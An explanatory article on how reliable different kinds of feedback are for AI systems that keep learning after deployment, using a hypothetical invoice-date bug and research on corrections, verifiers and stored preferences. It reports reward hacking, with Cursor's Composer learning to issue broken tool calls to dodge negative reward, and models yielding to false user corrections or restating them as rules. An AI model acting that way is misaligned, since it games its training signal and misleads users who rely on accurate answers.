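# How reliable different kinds of feedback are for AI systems that learn after deployment

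## What a deployed system can learn from, and what makes feedback reliable

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, traditionally stop learning when they are released. The developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and puts it into service, where it can repeat the same mistakes. Many current products keep learning after release. Some store notes about a user or a project and read them back later, and others use customers' reactions to train the model further. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines learning in deployment as an update to some writable state, such as an external memory or the weights, which the running system then reuses.

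The value of such learning depends on the feedback, and feedback from ordinary use varies widely in quality. It comes from people, programs, events weeks later, and the model itself.

### An invoice export with the wrong dates

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding assistant to fix the dates in the invoice files the company exports for customers. The assistant drafts a patch (a set of changes to the code). A user looks at the output and tells the assistant to put the day before the month, which it does. The assistant then reviews the finished patch and approves it. The patch passes three automated tests, none of which checks time zones, and a colleague merges it into the company's code unchanged.

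Six weeks later, a customer finds invoices dated a day early. The code takes each date from UTC, the world's reference time, so an invoice issued in Berlin at half past midnight carries the previous day's date. The assistant's review missed this because it relied on the same mistaken assumption about time zones as the patch.

The user's instruction was correct but unrelated to the bug. The merge, the tests and the review were all positive feedback on a faulty patch. Only the complaint was about the fault, and it came six weeks after the code went live.

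### From an interaction to a change

In every version of this process an interaction produces a signal, someone or something interprets the signal, and a part of the system changes.

The need to interpret feedback is easy to overlook. "Write the day before the month" might apply to this file, to everything this user asks for, or to every export the company makes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a method that makes interpretation an explicit step. A frozen copy of the model splits a user's message into its smallest self-contained parts, then decides whether each part supports a new default, a change that holds only under some condition, or no change. The splitting matters because one message can contain both a correction and a new request, and a new request is not evidence that the earlier output was bad.

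What a system learns from feedback can be stored in four places. The most temporary is the current conversation, where the feedback stays in the text the model reads before its next attempt. (A strict reading of Niu and colleagues' definition might exclude this, since nothing outlasts the conversation.) Feedback stored this way can still help a good deal. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on repeated attempts at the same problems. On coding tasks, the average best score within 20 rounds was 66.4% when the models saw only their earlier attempts, 73.4% when they also saw a model's critique of their work, and 75.0% when they saw results from public tests.

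A user's stored preferences last longer. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 with notes it wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". Since 2025 a background process has also drawn conclusions from past chats, so a user who once mentioned being vegetarian can get vegetarian meal plans without repeating it.

An AI system can share its memory between users. For example, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores what GitHub calls repository-level facts, such as a project's conventions and build commands, and makes them available to everyone who uses Copilot's memory on that project.

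Finally, a deployed system can learn by updating its weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, converts users' responses to its Composer model into rewards, uses them to adjust the weights, and tests the updated model for regressions before release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a new version can ship as often as every five hours. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), weight updates are generally slower but more stable than changes to memory, prompts and tools, which are easier to undo.

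Weight updates of this kind use reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ gets an "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

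where $r_i$ is its reward, the mean and standard deviation run over the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the assistant writes eight patches and two pass the tests, for a reward of 1 each against 0 for the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing patches get an advantage of roughly +1.7 and the failing ones −0.6. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the exercise. Nowhere does the formula contain the true quality of a patch. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, note that the algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, mistakes included.

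### Five kinds of feedback

An *explicit correction* is a statement or edit by a person indicating that the output was wrong or should have been different. It usually arrives within minutes, and it can contain the right answer. Users can give one in ordinary conversation as well as through a feedback form. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes using a language model to find and categorise the feedback that users gave in whole conversations. A user who writes "that's the wrong format" is giving an explicit correction, although researchers sometimes call such remarks "implicit" because they are unsolicited.

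A correction can also be false. In *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), agents acting in simulated environments add their observations directly to their beliefs, but treat a user's correction as a hypothesis until their existing beliefs entail or contradict it, or they check it themselves. That seems right for claims of fact. But a correction like "day before month" expresses what the user wants, so the assistant has little to check except how widely the preference applies.

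*Implicit acceptance* is user behaviour that a system treats as approval, such as keeping the output, merging it, or not complaining. Users often don't know they are giving this feedback. It can arrive within the hour or build up gradually as the output stays in place, and it typically carries only one bit of information. When acceptance or a rating such as a thumbs-up is used as a reward, it becomes an *approval signal*, which is evidence that the user was content but doesn't show why.

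An *executable verifier* is a program, such as a test suite, answer checker or proof checker, that runs or checks the output and returns a verdict. This takes seconds or minutes. The verdict may be only a pass or fail, though error messages and logs can show where the output went wrong. Someone has to write the check, often before the output exists, and in the invoice case nobody wrote one for time zones.

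A *delayed outcome* is a real-world consequence that someone observes days or months after delivery, such as an incident, a reversal of the change, or a returning customer. The customer reported the exact symptom (a date one day early) but not which line of code or later patch had caused it.

*Self-critique* is a judgement of an output by the model that produced it, or by a copy of that model. A system can get it immediately, at any length, for every output. A judgement from a different model is not self-critique, but some published results mix the two. In Tu and colleagues' "model feedback", for example, the critic can be the same model or a different one.

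*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests how much the amount of information in feedback matters. An agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times. Its model's weights stayed frozen, but it could write lessons to a memory after each attempt. With one bit of feedback, success or failure, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. With the verified sequence of actions after each failure, it rose to 2.6 times. The correction presumably helped more because it supports a rule about what to do, while one bit after a failure supports only a warning against what the agent just tried. However, both signals were free of error, and the agent repeated the same requests. The results therefore show how much richer feedback helps when it is correct, but not how often it is correct.

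### The properties that make a signal reliable

"Reliable" covers several properties that can come apart, and a signal may do well on some of them and terribly on others.

The *objective* is what the work was for. The company wanted invoices with the correct dates, and the three tests accurately checked something narrower. Whether the tests made an error depends on what counts as good work. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about mathematics. If the aim is sound reasoning, then approving a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a mistake, even though the answer checker worked correctly.

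Once the objective is fixed, a signal that returns approve or reject can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* approves bad work and a *false negative* rejects good work. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad work that the signal approves, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of good work that it rejects. Youden's J, a statistic that originally summarised the performance of diagnostic tests, combines them:

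$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

J is the rate at which good work gets approved minus the rate at which bad work does. A perfect signal has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a negative J means that bad work gets approved at a higher rate than good work.

Suppose engineers carefully re-examine 200 old patches and find 100 good and 100 bad. The test suite had passed 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, so the FNR is 0.10, the FPR is 0.30, and J is 0.60. If a pass earns a reward of 1, good patches earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.3. Reinforcement learning that compares patches with one another cancels the 0.3 that both receive, so the model learns from the remaining gap of 0.6, which equals J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with noisy rewards, therefore recommends measuring J early, because more training will not fix the result if J is zero or below.

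J doesn't measure what share of approved patches are good, because that also depends on how good the assistant is. For example, the same test suite has a J of 0.60 whether 80% or 20% of 1,000 new patches are good. In the first case, 780 patches pass and 60 of those are bad, or about 8%. In the second, 420 pass and 240 of those are bad, or 57%.

J also doesn't distinguish between the two directions of error. Among the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect, a language model judging answers to a set of mathematics problems had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%, while a trained scoring model, on different data, had an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%. Their J values are close, at about 0.50 and 0.59, although the judge accepted a third of the wrong answers and the scoring model rejected well over a third of the right ones.

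Measuring any of these rates requires a sample whose true quality someone has established by other means. This is easy for mathematics problems with known answers. For merged patches, someone has to re-examine the patches, as the engineers above did, which is presumably why teams seldom do it.

The reliability of feedback also depends on the pattern of its errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random from systematic errors. Random errors are equally likely for all outputs of the same true quality, so every bad patch has the same chance of being accepted. Systematic errors depend on other features of the output, such as whether a patch involves time zones or contains a certain word. A model can learn to produce or avoid those features, so systematic errors can become more or less common as it trains, while random errors stay at the same rate.

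The distinction also determines whether a second opinion is worth having. Suppose three reviewers each approve 30% of bad patches. If their errors are random and independent, all three will approve a given bad patch only 2.7% of the time. If they share a mistaken belief about time zones, all three will approve the invoice patch every time, and their agreement will look reassuring. Real automated judges tend towards shared errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

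Some cases produce no signal at all. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the objective. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures.

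Some gaps in feedback are harder to notice. Cursor reports that a newer version of Tab, its autocomplete model, makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users probably saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which is a benefit. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether some of the withheld suggestions would have been useful, because users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see.

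*Delay* limits what a signal can still influence. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The invoice complaint took six weeks to arrive, which is about 200 versions later at a rate of one new version every five hours.

The last property is *scope*, meaning the users, tasks and period to which a learned change applies. A signal can be fully reliable within one scope and misleading in a wider one. The user who asked for day before month knew their own preference best, but their request is poor evidence for what the *shared default* should be, which is the behaviour that the system shows to everyone unless told otherwise. Copilot stores user-level preferences separately from facts about a repository. Since a change that GitHub (2026) announced in May, the prompt that asks permission to save an entry also shows which of the two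 it will be.

Scope also includes time. Copilot checks a repository fact against the current code before using it, and deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. These rules guard against stale information, but they wouldn't have helped much with the invoices. A note that "the export uses UTC dates" would pass the check for as long as the bug remained, because it describes the code accurately. If no one touched the export, Copilot would have deleted the note two weeks before the customer complained.

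## Explicit corrections: what they tell a system that it could not find alone

The customer who found the misdated invoices could have reported the problem in several ways. If the customer had written "These dates are wrong," the assistant would have learned only that its patch failed. "Invoices issued just after midnight show the previous day" would have pointed to the fault, and "Take the date from Berlin time instead of UTC" would have supplied the fix. All of these are explicit corrections, but they save the assistant very different amounts of work and do different amounts of damage if the customer is mistaken.

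### What each grade of correction rules out

A user who tells a coding assistant that its patch is wrong rules out only that patch, and the assistant still has to find the fault itself. Pointing to the faulty part narrows the search to one place. Supplying the correct patch ends the search, and the assistant can compare it with the failed attempt to see where the attempt went wrong. The comparison doesn't necessarily show why, so the assistant may still have to work out what the fix implies for the next file.

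*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much these differences matter in an idealised problem, where a learner has to find a hidden solution of $L$ steps with $|S|$ options per step. Its measure of difficulty is, roughly, the largest number of attempts that can each still teach the learner something new about which solutions earn a reward. If the feedback shows only whether the whole solution is right, this number grows like $|S|^L$, because the learner may have to try every combination. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the number grows like $|S| \times L$, because the learner can work out one step at a time. If it also corrects that step, the number grows like $L$. If it gives the complete solution, the number is constant.

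With ten options and five steps, that is on the order of 100,000 attempts, 50, 5, and 1.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the learner has no information about which options are more plausible. Language models usually have some, so "this is wrong" is often enough for them to find the fault. The calculation also assumes that the feedback is right on average, which is a strong assumption for feedback from users.

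In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, where the feedback was error-free, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts without memory, 10.3% with one-bit verdicts, and 17.0% with full corrections. The researchers work for the company that sells the memory system they tested.

The difference is clearer on the 84 of 97 tasks that the model never solved in four attempts without memory. It solved 5 of them at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. In every condition it could search about 700 documents containing the bank's policies, so it had access to the rules even for the tasks it failed, and the corrections supplied the actions those rules required.

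When the agent learned from corrections, it was less likely to repeat a success: after solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts. One plausible reason is that an agent given only verdicts has to find each solution itself before it can keep it, while a correction may give it a rule it can't apply reliably. Each condition was run once, and the uncertainty around this difference is wide. The main result also held on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

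### Do real users' corrections help?

Chatbot users are less careful than a benchmark's evaluator, and they rarely say when they are giving feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to flag messages in which users praised an answer, rephrased a request, pointed out an error (with or without a fix), or asked for something that was missing. When tested on conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, the model found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

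The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint was useful for training. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, wrote two sets of new answers to the original requests, one from the request alone and one after also reading the original answer and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind.

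On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons. With the WildChat data, for example, Vicuna's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, using the complaints lowered the score in all four comparisons. With the WildChat data, Vicuna fell from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral from 51.7 to 31.8.

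Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions closely. Suppose someone asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. The training example pairs the first message with a labelled plot. This teaches the model the wrong lesson if only this user wanted labels, so the problem is partly whether the correction applies to most people.

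They also used a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to compare the two sets of answers directly. On the LMSYS data, it scored the answer informed by the complaint higher in 19% of cases when given only the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. By this measure, the complaints seemed almost useless.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that complaints help and that automatic judges miss the improvement. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model make four corrupted versions of each, 2,000 in all, so that they could be sure of the right answer. The model swapped a cause with its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command that deletes inactive users loses the words "where status is inactive", so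 it deletes all users.

A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the corrupted answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. When the complaint included the fix, the large model repaired 95.6% of the answers, compared with 86.3% without a complaint. The small model repaired 77.9%, compared with 42.7%. (The paper's tables put the small model's figures at 80.8% and 49.2%, which makes the gap slightly smaller.)

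The researchers also tried weaker complaints on a subset of the answers. The table gives the share of answers repaired after each grade of complaint, with figures from the paper's tables.

| What the model received | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| "This is wrong" | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What is wrong | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

The order matches what theory predicts, although the steps are far smaller than in the worst case. The table probably understates the value of "this is wrong", because the models were told to revise their answers even without a complaint, which a deployed assistant usually doesn't do.

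The researchers took 1,000 cases of real conversations from another public collection, keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. The large model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The small model resolved it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without.

These figures deserve much less confidence than the synthetic ones. When people checked a sample of the verdicts on whether a revision had resolved the issue, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 on the synthetic data but only 0.24 on the real data. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.) The test also measures whether the revision did what the user wanted, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the complaint. Satisfying the complaint meant fixing the answer in the synthetic cases, where the complaint was true by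 construction, but a real user's complaint might be false.

The paper's case against automatic judges is stronger. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the better of two revisions without showing it the complaint. They then looked only at pairs in which just the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the fault. On the synthetic data, the judge picked that revision 54.6% of the time when the large model had written the pair and 80.9% when the small model had. On the real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%. Revisions written without a complaint contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have rewarded.

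Judges also did worse on faults that they had trouble repairing themselves, and self-critique has the same problem. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for faults it needed the complaint to fix.

This explains a good part of what Liu and colleagues found, but not all of it. Their 19% came from a reward model that wasn't given the complaint and could easily miss a repair, but the 48% came from one that was given it. The training results are even harder to explain this way. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions, so a general bias toward polished answers doesn't obviously account for gains on one and losses on the other.

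Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a true correction helps a model repair the answer it refers to. They expect this result to carry over to training, but they trained no models. Their result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that thousands of complaints, turned into general lessons, can make a small and now fairly old model worse at following detailed requests.

### Challenges that contain no information

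Users sometimes object to answers that were fine. *WildReward* (2026), which also mined WildChat for feedback, reports that people often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. It used another model to find these complaints and corrected about 572 labels while building a dataset of roughly 186,000 examples. That share is small, but it covers only refusals and doesn't measure how often users are mistaken about facts.

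A challenge can change a model's answer even if it contains no information about whether the answer is right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with the same words: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This challenge has a Youden's J of zero as a signal of quality, because it rejects good and bad answers at the same rate. Yet when Qwen3-4B could write a full reply to the challenge, its accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark rose by 5.7 percentage points.

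The model had changed its mind in both directions. It repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $k$ the share of right answers abandoned, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

which is positive as long as $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Here the break-even point was 76% and the model started at 66%, so the challenges helped. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (a few sentences), the model repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers and gained nothing.

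The challenge added no information, so the improvement must have come from the second look, which the system could have taken without a user. When a model changes its answer after "are you sure?", the change doesn't show that the user had information the model lacked. Real users presumably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, so their doubts carry some information. The amount has to be estimated from how often their past challenges were right, not from whether the model changes its answer.

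### When models accept false corrections

A user who confidently supplies a wrong answer is a harder test. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user ask eight recent models a question, then push a wrong answer for three turns. The models, which had their extended reasoning switched off, ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles.

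The researchers measured how hard each false claim about a puzzle was to check by computing the smallest number of clues needed to refute it. The models gave in 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16.

Models mostly deferred when they didn't know the answer. On the difficult puzzles, they adopted the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. Yang and colleagues reran two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning. The two models solved nearly all the reasoning problems they finished, and adopted no wrong answer in about 1,200 conversations.

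Other measurements of what models do when they know the answer are less reassuring. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction and reports that a GPT model gave up answers it had got right in 17–19% of trials, and a Llama model in 23–32%. *SPINE* (2026), which applies pressure over many turns, found that every model it tested abandoned more correct positions as the conversation went on.

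In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in scenes where a user insists, begs or flatters, and found that newer models give in less. Models with greater general capability also tended to give in less often, with a rank correlation between −0.64 and −0.69.

A model resists false corrections best on questions where it can check the answer, but it needs corrections least on those questions. A true correction could teach it the most on a question it can't solve, but there it has little basis for telling a true correction from a false one. More reasoning helps by letting the model check some answers it otherwise couldn't. It won't help if the answer depends on something that only the user could know.

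When an agent stores a false correction, the error can carry into later conversations. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They had users make questionable claims to agents that can write their own notes, then started a new conversation in which the agent could see the notes but not the original chat. In one example, the user insists that throwing away belongings is never right. When the agent is later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it recommends cataloguing every item.

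Across sixteen models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Saving the claim may not explain the whole gap, since an agent that tends to agree with a claim is probably also more likely to save it. In 38.8% of runs, the saved version also stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it, so a tentative opinion could come back as a fact or a rule.

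The damage was hard to undo. In tests with one model, editing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced the failure rate only from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other.

### When the expert is wrong

Even corrections written by experts can be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with the contributors' own solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases. A system that had learned from the original solutions to these problems would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

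There are other cases like this. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine questions from six well-known benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. The physicists reviewed 98 questions from the physics part of that exam on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question or its reference answer was defective in 86 of these, and the model was at fault in 8. In a benchmark on condensed matter physics, 30 of the 50 questions needed repair or removal.

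The 98 questions are not a fair sample of expert answers, because Ansari and colleagues chose them for the model's repeated failures. What they show is how to interpret a disagreement between an expert and a strong model. Suppose an expert is right with probability $h$, the model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the model are

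$$\frac{m\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-m)}.$$

If an expert is right 95% of the time and the model is right 70% of the time, the expert will be right in about 89% of their disagreements, and the system should nearly always accept the correction. If the model improves to 98%, the expert will be right in only about 28% of them, even though the expert is just as careful as before. These figures assume that the two make mistakes independently, but experts and models probably find some of the same questions hard, so the real numbers will differ. Still, the value of a correction depends on how good the system already is at that kind of task, and it can fall quickly as the system improves.

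The formula applies to questions with a right answer that both sides are trying to find, not to preferences such as the date format. It also isn't much use when the assistant can check the correction directly. For example, the assistant can open an invoice issued at half past midnight and check its date, without estimating how reliable the customer is about invoice dates.

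## When a personal preference is stored as a general rule

The user who asked for dates to be written with the day before the month could have used the same words to express a personal preference, a team convention, or a requirement of the task, perhaps because the customers' accounting software accepts only that format.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal assistants, marks the scope of a preference by writing it as $p_{u,c,a}^{(t)}$, the setting that user $u$ wants for attribute $a$ (such as the date format) in context $c$ at time $t$. A correction reveals one such value. Storing that value as a general rule extends it to other users, other contexts or later times, where it may be wrong even if the correction was true.

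### Taste or requirement?

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* contains a formal test for whether a piece of feedback should change what everyone gets. Its method, called SLIFT, applies the test to each part of a user's message separately. Let $V(x)$ be the set of answers that meet every requirement a reader could infer from the task $x$, and let $V(x;c)$ be the answers in that set that also satisfy a part $c$ of the feedback:

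$$V(x;c) = \{\,y \in V(x) : y \text{ satisfies } c\,\}.$$

The part is a *Fix* if every valid answer satisfies it, so that $V(x;c) = V(x)$, and a *Spec* if only some do. It is *Null* if it gives no usable direction, for instance because it is vague, conflicts with the task or asks for something new.

"Day before month" can get any of these labels, depending on how much context counts as part of the task. The request is a Fix if the task includes a file specification that requires the day first. It is a Spec if there is no specification, because files with the month first are also valid. It is Null if the specification requires the month first, because no valid answer satisfies the request. A team convention is a Fix if it appears in the files the assistant has, and a Spec if the team never wrote it down.

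The model that assigns the labels is given the task and one part of the feedback, with instructions not to treat a user's later request as evidence that the task required it. On feedback from real chats, one of the two models tested labelled 19.4% of the parts as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a much larger share of real feedback, 47.9%, applied to all users, but their criterion was looser, since everyone may welcome a change that the task didn't require.

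SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns the Fixes. The frozen model reads the task together with the Fixes and goes through the original answer, predicting each next token (roughly a word or part of one). The Generalist learns to make the same predictions without seeing the Fixes. At each token it minimises

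$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^G \,\|\, p^H) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p^G \,\|\, p^B),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, $p^G$ is the Generalist's predictions, $p^H$ the frozen model's predictions with the Fixes in view, and $p^B$ its predictions without them. The second term, with $\lambda = 0.5$, discourages changes that the Fixes don't call for.

The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs when to intervene. It reads the task and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, which leaves the answer unchanged, or APPLY with a short instruction for one revision. Its training examples include a Spec only if the task or the answer makes it relevant. In one test, a user wanted an email asking their manager for feedback on a dashboard, and the Specialist output an instruction to make the draft easier for a busy manager to scan.

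Neither adapter has information about who the user is. If the day-first format was only a personal preference and nothing in the task indicated it, the Specialist should learn not to change date formats, and the user would have to repeat the request next time. SLIFT can keep one user's preference from affecting other users, but a system also needs a separate memory to apply that preference for the user who has it.

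The researchers trained two small open models on feedback from simulated users and separately on feedback from real chats. The table shows the average score on new tasks from MemoryBench, a benchmark of learning from feedback, after training on simulated feedback. It also shows the share of prompts passed on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as word limits, after training on real feedback.

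| Version | Qwen3-8B, MemoryBench | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Ministral3-14B, MemoryBench | Ministral3-14B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2 | 82.6% | 49.8 | 65.9% |
| Learns from the whole message (SDPO, an earlier method) | 49.6 | 79.8% | 48.7 | 63.5% |
| Labels assigned without seeing the task | 51.1 | 83.0% | 50.7 | 67.3% |
| Fixes only | 51.9 | 84.4% | 51.4 | 67.3% |
| Fixes and Specs both become defaults | 52.3 | 82.9% | 51.1 | 67.6% |
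| Specialist trained without KEEP examples | 51.2 | 72.2% | 50.9 | 57.6% |
| Full SLIFT | 55.9 | 86.4% | 53.2 | 69.7% |

Turning Specs into defaults worked about as well as discarding them. They helped only when a separate adapter could select whether to use them, and that adapter had to learn when not to. Without KEEP examples, both models scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower on instruction following than before any training. The full version changed few answers. With Ministral3-14B, the Specialist revised 13% of answers on IFEval and none of its answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on another benchmark.

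Learning from the whole message also made both models worse at following instructions. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that training on complaints hurt performance on detailed requests, and it suggests that mixing tastes with requirements was part of the problem in their study.

The labels are imperfect. A stronger model checked 500 parts of real feedback labelled as Fixes, agreed with 84.4% of the labels, and considered another 44 parts (8.8%) optional. If it was right, about 9% of the "requirements" that the Generalist learned from real chats were personal preferences. The benchmarks measure general quality, so they can't show whether two users with opposite tastes would both be satisfied.

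The definition is hardest to apply when the task is ambiguous. Suppose a user writes "fix the dates in the invoice export", the assistant corrects the issue dates, and the user replies, "I meant the due dates." If "the dates" meant all of them, every valid answer corrects the due dates, so the reply is a Fix. If correcting either kind would have been valid, the reply is a Spec. If the request meant only the issue dates, the reply is a new request, so it is Null. Classifying the reply requires knowing which answers are valid, $V(x)$, but that is what the user and the assistant disagreed about.

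SLIFT's instructions resolve this by requiring unclear cases to be labelled Null. This makes sense for a shared default, because the next user may well mean the issue dates. But the label discards the best available evidence of what this user meant. The most useful lesson might be to ask which dates a user means before changing any, but a system can't learn that from a reply it has labelled Null.

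### How many users have to share a preference

A preference doesn't have to be a requirement to make a good default. Suppose the assistant writes the month first and its developer considers switching everyone to the day first. A share $q$ of users would prefer this and gain $b$ each, while the rest would lose $c$ each. The average change per user is

$$q\,b - (1-q)\,c,$$

which is positive only if

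$$q > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the switch is a net benefit if more than a third of users want it. The threshold rises with the harm to the others. If customers read 03/04 as the wrong day and pay late, $c$ might be 4, and more than 80% of users would have to want the switch.

Complaints are a poor way to estimate $q$, because satisfied users rarely say anything. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users prefer the day first, and 30% of them ask for it, while 1% of the 800 who like the current format say so. The developer hears from 60 people who want the change and 8 who don't, so 88% of the comments support a switch that only 20% of users want. With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, switching gains 200 and loses 400.

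After the switch, 800 users have a reason to complain. If 30% of them do, the developer gets 240 requests to switch back, and a system that followed the majority of its feedback could keep switching between the two formats. Dividing the original 60 requests by 1,000 users would give 6%, which is too low because another 140 users wanted the change but didn't ask for it. To estimate $q$ properly, the developer would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who never comment.

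Saving the preference for only one user keeps it from making results worse for everyone else. The same calculation still applies to that user's own tasks, with $q$ as the share of those tasks where the preference fits. For example, someone who wants the day first on German invoices may need the month first on American ones.

### Learning scope from edits and instructions

Two methods from 2024 tried to learn where a preference applies. One is CIPHER, introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), which learns from the edits people make to a draft before using it. It works within a general framework called PRELUDE, which measures the user's editing effort as the number of tokens they insert, delete or replace. CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains an edit, such as "bullet points,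 brief", and stores the description with a numerical summary of the context. For a new task, it finds the most similar past contexts, merges their preferences and adds the result to the prompt.

In the experiments, GPT-4 played a user whose taste depended on the kind of document. The user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews, and the assistant had to work out the pattern without knowing where each document came from. Across 200 rounds, CIPHER's output needed less editing than that of the comparison methods.

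CIPHER handles scope by assuming that similar contexts call for similar preferences. This is reasonable when tastes follow document types, as they did by design in this study. An edit is also ambiguous because it doesn't include the user's reason, as a written correction can. A user who deletes a paragraph may dislike long summaries, or that paragraph may have been wrong.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested 100 written instructions, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," on a small model, Mistral-7B. When the instruction was in the prompt, the model followed it well where it applied, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 1 is the largest improvement. But its behaviour also changed by 0.50 on requests where the instruction didn't apply, even though the prompt told it to be selective.

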